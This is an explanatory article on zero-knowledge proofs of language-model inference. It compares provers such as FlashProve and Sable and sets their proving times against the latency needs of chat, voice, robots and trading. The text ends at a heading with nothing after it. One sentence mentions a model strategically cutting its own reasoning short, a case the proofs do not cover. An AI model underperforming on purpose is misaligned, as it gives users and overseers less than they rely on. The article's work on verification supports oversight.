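# Why zero-knowledge proofs of AI inference are slower than the inference itself

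## What a zero-knowledge proof of AI inference shows

Inference means running a trained AI model, as when a user sends a prompt and the model computes a reply. A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a file that lets anyone check that a particular model computed a particular reply. It does not reveal the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which many companies keep secret. Making the proof takes far more computation than making the reply, and the proof usually arrives seconds or minutes after the reply.

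People want such proofs because they mostly use large models by sending text to a company's server and getting text back. They cannot tell which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A routing service may have swapped in a cheaper model, or an attacker may have tampered with the text on its way out. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the provider itself could quietly save money by storing the weights at lower precision, skipping layers or cutting the reasoning budget. A suspicious client can rerun the model and compare the results only if the weights are public. Auditors also worry that a safety evaluation may no longer be valid once the developer has modified the model, a concern that drew a lot of attention at a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* by the research organization FAR.AI.

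### How a language model writes a reply

Before a language model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving the results of model evaluations, writes down the computation that Llama, Qwen and similar models have in common. With the weights left implicit, it is

$$h^{(0)} = \text{Embed}(x), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = \text{Block}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad z = h^{(L)}W_{\text{out}}.$$

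Here *x* is the sequence of tokens so far. The embedding step turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the *L* blocks, or layers, then transforms those lists, mostly by multiplying them by matrices of weights. The last multiplication yields *z*, a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks the next token, usually at random but with higher-scoring tokens more likely.

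Inside each block, the numbers at one position depend only on that position and earlier ones. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the GPU can process every position in parallel. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the reply. In the next phase, called decode, the model runs again for each additional token, because each run needs the previous token as input. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs, one after another, and most services show each token to the user as it appears.

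A provider can generate the whole reply by ordinary inference and then prove the separate steps in parallel, as South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The prover doesn't have to wait for tokens because it already has all of them. This advantage disappears if someone requires a proof of each token before the next one is sent.

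### Provers and verifiers

The prover, here the company running the model, makes the proof. The verifier, for example a customer or an auditor, checks it.

A proof system is *complete* if an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. In practice, designers accept a small failure rate. Song, for example, aims for an honest service to fail on at most about one reply in a million. A proof system is *sound* if no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. It has *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers test for this by asking whether someone who knew only the statement could have written messages that look just like the real ones. It is *succinct* if the proof is short and checking it takes much less work than redoing the computation.

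A system can have some of these properties and lack others. *Sable* (2026) describes a prover for language models that is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some of the intermediate values, so a company that used it to serve a secret model would eventually reveal the model. Zero knowledge also covers only what the designers chose to hide. A proof from South and colleagues' system hides the model's weights but still reveals its general type. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) hides the weights and intermediate values from whoever checks the proof, but the provider still sees the user's prompt.

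Soundness depends on randomness. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends challenges that the prover cannot predict. A cheating prover with a 50% chance of passing each challenge will pass twenty in a row about once in a million attempts. But both parties have to be present, and a recording of the exchange may not convince anyone else, since the two could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

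A non-interactive proof is a single message that anyone can check later. Designers usually make one with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the prover derives each challenge from a hash of everything it has fixed so far. A hash function turns data into a short, unpredictable-looking number, so the prover can't choose the challenge, but it can change its data and try again in private as often as its computers allow. Designers therefore have to leave a wide margin. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ tries and, by default, keeps the chance that even one unacceptable reply gets through below 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion. Cryptographers call a succinct, non-interactive, zero-knowledge proof a zk-SNARK, and most of the systems for AI inference aim for this form.

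### One request from start to finish

Before serving any users, the provider computes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint, and finding different weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If the commitment is also hiding, nobody can learn the weights from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to those weights takes about 39 minutes, but the provider does it only once and can use the result for roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads 6.5 MB, which is small compared with the weights.

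A client sends a prompt. In Song's design, the client also sends a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the provider cannot reuse an old reply and its proof. The model then generates its reply as usual.

Next the provider needs the witness, which consists of all the intermediate values of the computation. It can record them while the model runs or recompute them afterward. Song separates the witness from the public statement, which the verifier sees. The statement includes the commitment, the request, the visible reply and the nonces. The witness also includes the provider's hidden instructions to the model, the model's private reasoning, and the output of tools such as a search engine, none of which the user sees. In this design the serving software saves values as it runs, and a separate prover starts work in the background once the reply is finished. That prover checks only a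 random sample of the computation, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof, but the steps happen in much the same order as for a full proof.

Then comes the expensive step. South and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Prove}(pk, W, x, y) \to \pi,$$

where *pk* is a proving key from a one-time setup, *W* the secret weights, *x* the input, *y* the output and *π* the proof. The prover restates the model's arithmetic as equations in a finite field, typically the whole numbers modulo a prime, and shows that the witness satisfies them, with tools such as sumcheck and lookup arguments. It sends the finished proof to the client. The client's software takes the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and either accepts or rejects.

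The proof can arrive with the reply or after it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that returns the two together, so the user waits for both. South and colleagues propose to "predict, then prove", with the provider sending the reply at once and the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterward. A late proof can expose a substituted model, but the client may already have acted on the output. For high-risk uses, South and colleagues keep the option of checking every proof before anyone uses the output.

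### Four quantities

Discussions of prover speed easily go wrong because speed can be measured in several ways. Suppose a provider collects 100 replies of 300 tokens each and makes one joint proof for all of them on a single GPU. Suppose also that making the proof takes 300 seconds and checking it takes 2 seconds.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | The wait from the start of a proof to its completion | 300 seconds |
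| Proving throughput | Tokens per second, averaged over the whole batch | 30,000 ÷ 300 = 100 tokens per second |
| Proving overhead | Time or GPU time to prove a computation, divided by that needed to run it | Depends on the baseline |
| Verification time | The time the verifier needs to check a finished proof | 2 seconds |

If each user receives text at 50 tokens per second, the prover handles tokens twice as fast as any one user receives them. But a user whose reply took 6 seconds to arrive still waits 300 seconds for the proof, even if the prover starts as soon as the reply ends. A second GPU working on a second batch would double the throughput to 200 tokens per second but would not shorten that wait.

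The table leaves the overhead blank because it depends on which inference speed is used as the baseline. Inference servers handle many users together, and a busy GPU might write 10,000 tokens per second across all of them. It would write the 30,000 tokens in 3 seconds, which gives the prover an overhead of 100. A GPU serving a single user at 50 tokens per second would take 600 seconds, which gives the same prover an overhead of one half, meaning it is twice as fast as inference. For FlashProve, Pogorelec reports a throughput of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU and an overhead of about 72 times per GPU. Neither figure is a proving time, and the baseline is the same model running on eight H100s under vLLM, a standard program for serving models.

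### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof links the reply to the prompt and the committed weights. In Song's *FlashProve-Next*, the proof shows that the provider holds the record of a computation that fits the commitment, but not which GPU did the work. The provider could produce the record afterward, but this would save nothing, since it takes at least as much computation as honest inference. Full proofs have generally covered an integer version of the model, and Song objects that its results can diverge from those of the floating-point version that providers serve.

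The proof does not show that the reply is true or harmless. If the committed model produces a falsehood, or instructions for something dangerous, the proof is still valid. When a model looks something up, the proof can cover what the model did with the text it retrieved, but Song explicitly excludes the truth of that text from the guarantee. Song also excludes the case where a model strategically cuts its own reasoning short. In that case, the provider has run the right weights on the right prompt, but the client may still get less than the model can do.

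A commitment fixes a model's weights but doesn't show how good the model is. A company could train a poor model, commit to it, advertise it as excellent, and still produce a valid proof for every reply. South and colleagues address this with a separate set of proofs. The provider runs the committed model on a benchmark, proves each run, and publishes the score with a hash of the weights. A client who later receives a proof with the same hash knows that the reply came from the model that earned the score. In *zkLLMPoT*, an auditor chooses the evaluation, so the provider can't pick a test that favors its model. Either way, the client learns how the model did on that test, but has to judge how far the result carries over to its own questions.

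All of this assumes that the software does what the theory describes. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol's properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree, and the prover has no formal tooling. That lack of tooling matters less for the client than for the provider. Soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one, so a bug in the prover cannot by itself make a correct verifier accept a false statement. It could, however, make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights, which would harm the provider.

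Many providers use a second model, a classifier, as a safety filter on prompts or replies and block what it flags. A proof about the main model doesn't show that the filter ran. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of *FlashProve-Next* and suggests a separate commitment for them. The provider would then have to prove that the committed filter, given the reply, returned a score below the agreed threshold. This second proof takes additional time, and a client who wants evidence of the filter's approval before reading anything has to wait for it.

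## How quickly different AI systems need a check

How long a check can take depends partly on how fast the system runs and partly on what has to wait for the check. A client who wants proof that a safety filter approved a reply may not mind waiting a few seconds to read the reply, but a robot arm could hit someone in that time.

### What waits for the check

The strictest rule is that no token reaches the user until a verifier has approved it. Every token then takes

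$$t_{\text{token}} = t_{\text{generate}} + t_{\text{prove}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{verify}}.$$

A provider can instead hold back a whole reply, or an action such as a payment, and release it after a single check. Or it can release the output immediately and let an auditor check it an hour or a month later. An audit can't stop a bad output, but a provider that expects to be audited has a reason not to cheat.

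Suppose a model writes a 500-token reply at 50 tokens per second, or 0.02 seconds per token, and that proving, sending and verifying take one second in all. The one-second figure is invented and optimistic, since real proofs for large models take much longer. Excluding the time to read the prompt, the user's wait is as follows.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Reply is complete |
|---|---|---|
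| No check | 0.02 seconds | 10 seconds |
| The model stops after each token for a check | 1.02 seconds | 510 seconds |
| One check of the complete reply | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| One check after every 100 tokens | 3 seconds | 11 seconds |

Checking each token makes a ten-second reply take eight and a half minutes. Checking the complete reply adds only a second, but the user sees nothing for eleven seconds. Checking in blocks avoids most of that wait, because the prover can work on one block while the model writes the next.

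The response takes 510 seconds if the model waits for each check before generating the next token. The model could instead keep generating tokens while the provider holds each one until it passes its check. Each token would then reach the user one second late, and the last would arrive after about 11 seconds. But the model generates a token every 0.02 seconds and each check takes one second, so the provider would have to run about 50 checks at the same time for this one user.

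The table also lists one second for every check, whether it covers one token or 500. In practice, a proof of the whole reply takes longer because it covers far more computation.

### Text

*Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), which proposes standard speed tests, sorts AI services by how long their users can wait. For chat and code completion, where people watch the text arrive, providers often aim to show the first token within 500 milliseconds. For search ranking, data extraction, and similar jobs, they commonly aim to deliver the complete answer within 5 seconds. In bulk work, such as summarizing a large archive, the delay for any one document hardly matters. A one-second check would by itself exceed the chat target, but it would fit within the five-second target if the model took less than four seconds.

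MLCommons (2026), the industry group that runs the MLPerf speed tests, allows more time for the first token but also limits the time for later ones. Its interactive test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, requires 99% of requests to get a first token within 2 seconds and allows 15 milliseconds for each output token. A more relaxed test of the same model allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds.

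A prover whose speed varies would struggle to meet the 99% requirement. In a cloud provider's test of the model Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU, posted on Hugging Face, the median wait for a first token was 0.7 seconds, but at the heaviest load the slowest 1% of requests waited about 19 seconds or more. A prover that usually takes a second but sometimes takes a minute would fail MLCommons' test in the same way.

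Users with very long prompts already wait longer. The research group Epoch AI timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off and fitted a curve to the results. By that curve, the first token takes about 1.3 seconds for a 50,000-token prompt and about 17 seconds for an 850,000-token prompt. Someone who has waited 17 seconds would hardly notice one more second, but a prover would also have to cover a much longer prompt.

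After the first token, the time available for a check shrinks to milliseconds per token. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard speed. The standard speed is therefore roughly 54 tokens per second, or about 19 milliseconds per token, close to the speed in the example above. NVIDIA reports 500 to 600 tokens per second per user for gpt-oss-120b on eight of its Blackwell GPUs, or about 2 milliseconds per token. On newer hardware, it reports 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, or 0.29 milliseconds per token. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this last speed, but StorageReview cautions that the test used a private, pre-release system, while the competing figures came from live services.

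If a model paused for each check and users accepted text at half the usual speed, the check could take at most 19 milliseconds per token on OpenAI's standard service and 2 milliseconds on the Blackwell system. Faster inference therefore leaves less time for the check. If proofs and inference both became ten times faster, the proof would still take the same multiple of the time per token.

The Blackwell system gets part of its speed from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. A prover could treat each accepted group as one unit. With groups of five, it would have about 10 milliseconds per group instead of 2 per token, which is still very little time.

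Delays accumulate over a session with an agent, which is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file search or a payment system. Each call to the model depends on the result of the last one, and NVIDIA says a session can run to hundreds of turns. A one-second check on each of 200 turns would add more than three minutes. But many turns only read files or search for information, so the agent could continue while the proofs for those turns run in the background, and wait for them only before it sends an email or changes a database. By then some of the earlier proofs might be ready.

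### Speech

In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) put the usual gap between speakers in conversation at about 200 milliseconds, although preparing something to say takes more than 600. They infer that listeners predict when the other person will finish and start preparing early. A later review, *Human turn-taking development*, cites a study of 24 languages in which the average gap was 59 milliseconds.

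Current voice systems are slower than this. In a small trial in *Voice-Light* (2026), with one operator and a server in the same region, the median time from the end of the user's speech to the first audio was 758 milliseconds over 36 turns. A one-second check would raise that to about 1.76 seconds. Standards differ on whether this is too slow. LiveKit's *Latency optimized inference* (2026) warns that conversation stops feeling natural after a few hundred milliseconds of delay, and that users start to talk over the agent or hang up. LiveKit sells low-latency voice services, so it has an interest in a strict standard. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a response as late only if it takes at least 2.75 seconds, or 4 seconds if the agent has to call a tool. The checked system would meet that standard, though the cutoffs are meant for sorting results and don't show how long callers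 will wait.

Systems that call several tools in a row have little time left for a proof. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on spoken requests that required this, and their latencies ranged from 4.25 to 10.12 seconds. If the two tests measured time in the same way, all six would miss *EVA-Bench*'s four-second cutoff before any proof began.

Speech has one advantage over text for a prover. LiveKit explains that speech software needs a complete first sentence before it can start talking, so checking one sentence at a time loses nothing. A 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The prover could use that time to check the next sentence, and the caller would hear a pause only before the first one.

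### Robots, cars and markets

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one run of such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors in the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The model therefore predicts a chunk of movements covering half a second to two seconds, and the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. During a chunk, the robot doesn't use new camera images to change its plan, so if someone moves the cup it is reaching for, the motor controllers still hold the planned position.

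A chunk looks like a natural unit to check before the robot moves. The trouble is that the plan gets older while the check runs. *vla.simd* (2026) gives conditions for keeping a robot supplied with movements despite a delay. If the controller uses *f* movements per second and each plan takes *T* seconds to arrive, the delay in control steps is

$$d = \lceil fT \rceil.$$

If the robot discards movements whose time has passed, and the model starts a new plan as soon as it finishes the previous one, each plan has to contain at least 2*d* movements. The first *d* cover the time spent computing the plan, and the next *d* keep the robot moving until the next plan arrives.

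Suppose a controller uses 30 movements per second and the model takes 0.1 seconds to run. Without a check, *d* is 3, a plan needs only 6 movements, and the robot acts on images 0.1 to 0.2 seconds old. A one-second check raises *d* to 33 and the plan to 66 movements. The robot would still move without interruption, but it would act on images 1.1 to 2.2 seconds old. *vla.simd* notes more generally that the rate at which a model supplies movements doesn't measure how often the robot responds to what it sees.

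Developers already give up useful computation to avoid delays. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a model that could estimate the depth of a scene before acting, but the developers left this feature off because it made the model too slow to control their four-legged robot. The humanoid model in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 movements at a time, but the robot carries out only 8 before the model takes a new image. One run of the model takes about 0.14 seconds, so a one-second check would take about seven times as long.

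Some industrial robot controllers need a new input every 2 milliseconds or less, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Most vision-language-action models run 3 to 10 times a second, so faster control software has to supply the inputs in between. A full proof of each model run would not cover what that software computes.

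Driver assistance systems have similar deadlines. If an emergency braking system waited one second for a check, a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour would cover about 28 meters before it began to slow down.

Automated trading is faster still, with decisions that take microseconds (millionths of a second). Even if a proof could be generated instantly, sending it could take too long. Light travels about 200 meters through optical fiber in a microsecond, so a proof takes 100 microseconds to reach a verifier 20 kilometers away. A verifier that had to approve each trade would need to be in the same building as the trading system, and checking the proof would still add time.

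### When a late check still helps

In the United States, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed loan application to tell the applicant its decision. If an AI model scores the application, even a proof that takes all night can be ready before the lender replies. A hospital that reviews its AI-assisted diagnoses every month has about as long to produce proofs for the review, though a doctor may have to act on a diagnosis at once.

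If the lender sends the decision before the check finishes and the check then fails, the lender can correct its records and reconsider the application. But it can't get back a house that the applicant lost to another buyer in the meantime. A trading firm can sometimes ask the exchange to cancel an obvious error, but it usually has to make the opposite trade at the current price. A later check can't undo a robot's collision. So a slow system may still need approval before it acts if its mistakes are permanent. An audit afterwards is often enough for a fast system whose mistakes are easy to repair.

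Waiting starts to matter at what Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call the commitment boundary. A system can revise its interpretation of a request until it crosses that boundary, when the interpretation becomes part of its stored information, a plan, or a command ready to run. If someone says "book a table for four" and then "sorry, five", a voice agent can start looking for restaurants at the first phrase, since a search is easy to discard, but it should have the model's output checked before it makes the booking. Xu and colleagues also separate choosing a tool from running it, and running it from getting the intended result. A proof of inference covers the model's choice of a booking command, but not whether the restaurant received it.

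Designers can sometimes give a slow prover time to finish by delaying an action while it is still easy to cancel. A bank can hold a payment as pending for ten minutes, and an email program can wait thirty seconds before sending. This doesn't work for braking, because delaying it is dangerous.

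## How long it takes to prove a model's output

The one-second check in the examples above is far quicker than any published proof of a complete pass through a large model. For models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the shortest proving times that developers have published are about 60 to 90 seconds for one request on one GPU. In 2024, a leading system needed more than 13 minutes for a smaller model.

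### The first proofs of language models

Most of these times are for a forward pass, one run of the model over a sequence of tokens. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU from 2020, to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a 2,048-token prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) converts this to 0.39 seconds per token.

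A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so this pass takes about 53 trillion operations. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, ordinary inference would take about a third of a second. By this rough estimate, the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

In 2025 zkGPT proved an inference of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU. GPT-2 is a 2019 model from OpenAI, and this version has 124 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the model in the zkLLM test. The total time is much shorter than zkLLM's 803 seconds, but Xia and colleagues infer from the sizes of the matrices that the input had only 32 tokens. If so, the proof took 0.68 seconds per token, which is slower than zkLLM despite the smaller model. Much of the difference probably comes from the hardware.

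A proof of one forward pass can cover a whole reply, even though the model took hundreds of passes to generate it. Once the reply is complete, the prover appends it to the prompt and runs the model once over the combined sequence. As in prefill, this pass handles every position, and it reproduces the scores from which the model chose each token. The prover then shows that each token of the reply is consistent with the scores at the preceding position. Without this method, the prover would need a new proof for every token and would prove the same prompt again each time.

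Two systems from 2026 prove whole replies in this way. DeepProve's peak speeds, on the faster of two CPU servers, were 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. zkAgent reports about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 in a 512-token test, down from 0.40 in an earlier version of the paper. Both systems are slow for such small models. On GPT-2, each proves about three tokens per second, while a typical chat service sends a user about 50.

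### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts: some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. Only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the prover's speed to three design choices. First, its work grows with the 17 billion active parameters instead of the full 400 billion. Second, it starts after the replies are finished and proves many requests together, much as a GPU processes many prompt tokens in parallel during prefill. Third, it keeps the weights in main memory and sends them through the GPU piece by piece, so a single H100 with 80 GB of memory is enough, although the machine also needs 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of main memory.

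The prover works on windows of up to 1,024 tokens, with the prompt and reply sharing that space. Its speed depends heavily on how many windows it proves at once:

| Windows in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | About 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 to 226 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | About 530 seconds |

Razzaq gives the speeds and the time for 24 windows, and the other two times follow from the speeds. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way of checking inference, also gives 58.8 seconds for a single window. Twenty-four windows take less than four times as long as one, because much of the work is the same however many windows there are. Going from 24 windows to 64 raises throughput by only about 11%, and the developers warn that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards. The familiar figure of 110 tokens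 per second is therefore close to the most this prover can do on one H100.

That figure counts every token in the windows, including the prompts, so FlashProve checks far fewer than 110 tokens of a reply each second. According to *Sable*, which describes a competing prover, FlashProve checks one output token per proof by default. Each proof covers the computation over a whole window and shows that a particular next token has the highest score. A batch of 24 windows therefore gives 24 checked tokens in about 221 seconds, or one about every nine seconds. Checking a 500-token reply this way would take 500 windows and about 77 minutes on one GPU.

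FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one pass, which is much more useful for chat. The test is looser, so a token can pass without having the highest score. Some looseness is hard to avoid because most services pick tokens partly at random. But FlashProve doesn't check the random choice, so a provider could steer the reply toward particular acceptable tokens. A reply that the provider cut short would also pass.

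The often-quoted figure of 16 million requests per 39-minute commitment assumes full batches. *Sable* gives the limit as 688,127 batches of up to 24 requests each, or about 16.5 million requests. A provider that proved every request separately, perhaps to shorten the wait, would have to commit again after 688,127 requests.

FlashProve proves a single window of about 1,000 tokens nearly 900 times faster than the only earlier proof of the same model. That proof took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

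Despite its name, *FlashProve-Next*, from late November 2026, is the work of an independent researcher, Song. It proves only random samples of the computation, so its results are not faster versions of what FlashProve does and do not replace these figures. Its main test took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters. Song also reports a proof in 1.49 seconds for the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that proof covers only one part of the design and uses pieces of the weights that the verifier can see.

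### Sable

Sable, a prover from MoonMath.ai, runs on one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU from the newer Blackwell generation with 96 GB of memory. Its main test model, Qwen2.5-32B, is dense, meaning that all of the model's roughly 32 billion parameters are active for every token.

Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and one of 16,384 tokens in 397.5 seconds. The proof covers every token of the reply, any random choice, and the rule that decides when the reply ends. This is more than FlashProve proves, and Sable does it for much longer texts. The proofs are for an integer version of the model, which the provider would also have to serve to its users.

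Proving time depends on the length of each sequence as well as the total number of tokens. Proving four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens in one proof takes 253.1 seconds, while proving a single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds. The single sequence takes longer because of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. It has about four times as many of these token pairs as the four shorter sequences combined.

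Proving times hardly vary from run to run. Three proofs of 4,096 random tokens took 92.47, 92.44 and 92.47 seconds, and ordinary text took about 92.3. The prover does the same work whatever the tokens are, so a difficult prompt can't slow it down. This would help a service that has to meet a deadline for 99% of requests, although a queue for the prover could still cause long waits. The one exception was Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, for which three proofs of four sequences took 462, 482 and 512 seconds. *Sable* does not explain the spread.

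These times exclude the commitment to the weights and the roughly 24 minutes Sable takes to compile its GPU programs on a new machine. They also exclude the extra time for the first proof after each restart, which takes 103 seconds instead of 92.5 in the shortest test. A provider would rarely face these delays, so the times fairly represent a service that runs all day.

The more serious gap is that the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. That doesn't matter for Qwen2.5-32B, since anyone can download it. A company with a secret model would need a version of the system that hides the weights. The system's developer hasn't built one yet, so we can't tell from the published times how long such a proof would take.

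At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and a proof of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. These costs may be acceptable for a loan decision or a safety evaluation but would be expensive for everyday chat.

### Attestable

The start-up Attestable reports the fastest proofs of single requests, at 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. FlashProve proves about 17 tokens per second for a single window on the same type of GPU, with a model that has about half as many active parameters.

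If the published speed held for short requests, Attestable could prove 1,000 tokens in about 19 seconds. But fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time on short requests, and the published speed doesn't show how large that overhead is. The figure comes from a company blog post, whereas anyone can download FlashProve and Sable and repeat their tests. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels the results as alpha, and the system currently accepts at most 16,000 tokens and uses whole numbers in its matrix multiplications.

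### The systems side by side

Where the developers give only a proving time, the throughput in the table is the number of tokens divided by that time. The last column follows Xia and colleagues in treating the first five systems as zero-knowledge. A dash means the result has no overhead figure.

| System | Model | Tokens covered | Hardware | Proving time or throughput | Overhead and baseline | Hides the weights? |
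|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s (2.6 tokens/s) | Over 2,000, by the estimate above | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 32 | CPU server | 21.8 s (1.5 tokens/s) | – | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole reply | CPU server | 2.9 tokens/s | – | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | Whole reply | CPU server | 1.4 tokens/s | – | Yes |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | CPU server | 3.3 tokens/s | – | Yes |
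| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | Up to 16,000 | One H100 | 53 tokens/s | – | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 | 221–226 s (111 tokens/s) | 72–94, against vLLM on eight H100s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s (44 tokens/s) | 50 against its own engine, about 90 against SGLang | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 253.1 s (65 tokens/s) | 45 against its own engine | No |
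| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s (41 tokens/s) | 41 against its own engine | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s (48 tokens/s) | 17 against its own engine | No |

Xia and colleagues warn that results like these are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. The models also differ greatly in size.

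Dividing the time per token by the number of active parameters removes some of that last difference. zkLLM took about 30 milliseconds per token for each billion parameters. Three separately built systems (FlashProve in full batches, Attestable, and Sable on Qwen2.5-32B) take between 0.5 and 0.8 milliseconds. They are roughly 40 to 60 times faster than zkLLM, and newer GPUs can explain only part of the gain.

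Sable is much slower per active parameter on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. It needs 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens, almost as long as for the dense model with ten times as many active parameters. *Sable* reports that FlashProve takes between a sixth and an eleventh as much time per active parameter as Sable does on this model. So a mixture of experts is quick to prove only if the prover is good at exploiting the inactive parameters.

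### Why the overhead depends on the baseline

Sable's developer measured inference speed in two ways. Sable's own serving engine, which runs exactly the integer model that the proof covers, took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of 4,080 tokens and write 16 more. The proof took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long. SGLang, a standard serving program, ran the original model in an 8-bit floating-point format and did about the same work in just over a second, so the proof took about 90 times as long as that.

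Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The factor of 50 is the time it takes to prove a computation divided by the time it takes to run that same computation. A provider would care more about the factor of 90, because without proofs it would have no reason to use the slower integer engine.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead against Sable's own engine is 17 to 21 times, the lowest in the table, mostly because the engine runs this model slowly. An overhead of 17 times and a proof of 84.7 seconds imply that the engine took about 5 seconds to run the model, while it ran the much heavier dense model in 1.86 seconds. An engine that ran the mixture-of-experts model faster would raise the overhead without changing the proof.

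The overhead also depends on the length of the reply. A GPU processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates reply tokens, but the proof takes about the same time however the tokens are split between prompt and reply. Sable's tests use long prompts and replies of only 16 tokens. If 2,000 of the 4,096 tokens were in the reply, Sable's engine would take about 75 seconds to generate them for a single user, at 37.4 milliseconds per token, and the overhead would fall to about 1.2. The overhead would be much higher when compared with a server handling many users at once.

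FlashProve's overhead of 72 is relative to vLLM running the model in an 8-bit format, and Song notes that this baseline measures prefill, the fast phase. Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 94 at the heaviest load. The overhead is higher there because the server used its GPUs more efficiently when it had more requests, not because the prover slowed down.

These factors compare GPU time, which adds up the time on all eight of the server's GPUs. The gap in elapsed time is wider because the prover uses only one GPU. A factor of 72 implies that the server could process a full batch of tokens in about 0.4 seconds, while the prover needs 221 seconds, more than 550 times as long.

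Even the factor of 94 may understate the overhead, because a better-optimized server would run the model faster. By a rough calculation, an overhead of 72 implies that each of the server's GPUs processed about 8,000 tokens per second. With 17 billion active parameters, that is about 270 trillion operations per second, or roughly a seventh of an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. At the heaviest load, it was still less than a fifth. No server reaches the peak, since the GPUs also have to move data and wait for each other, and a mixture of experts is especially hard to run efficiently. But if engineers could double the server's speed, the overhead would double to between about 140 and 190.

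The prover might have just as much room for improvement, since FlashProve is a research prototype and vLLM is a mature program that many companies use. The objection is a good reason not to treat 72 as a constant, but proving a batch takes 221 seconds however fast the server is.

### The factor of 1,000

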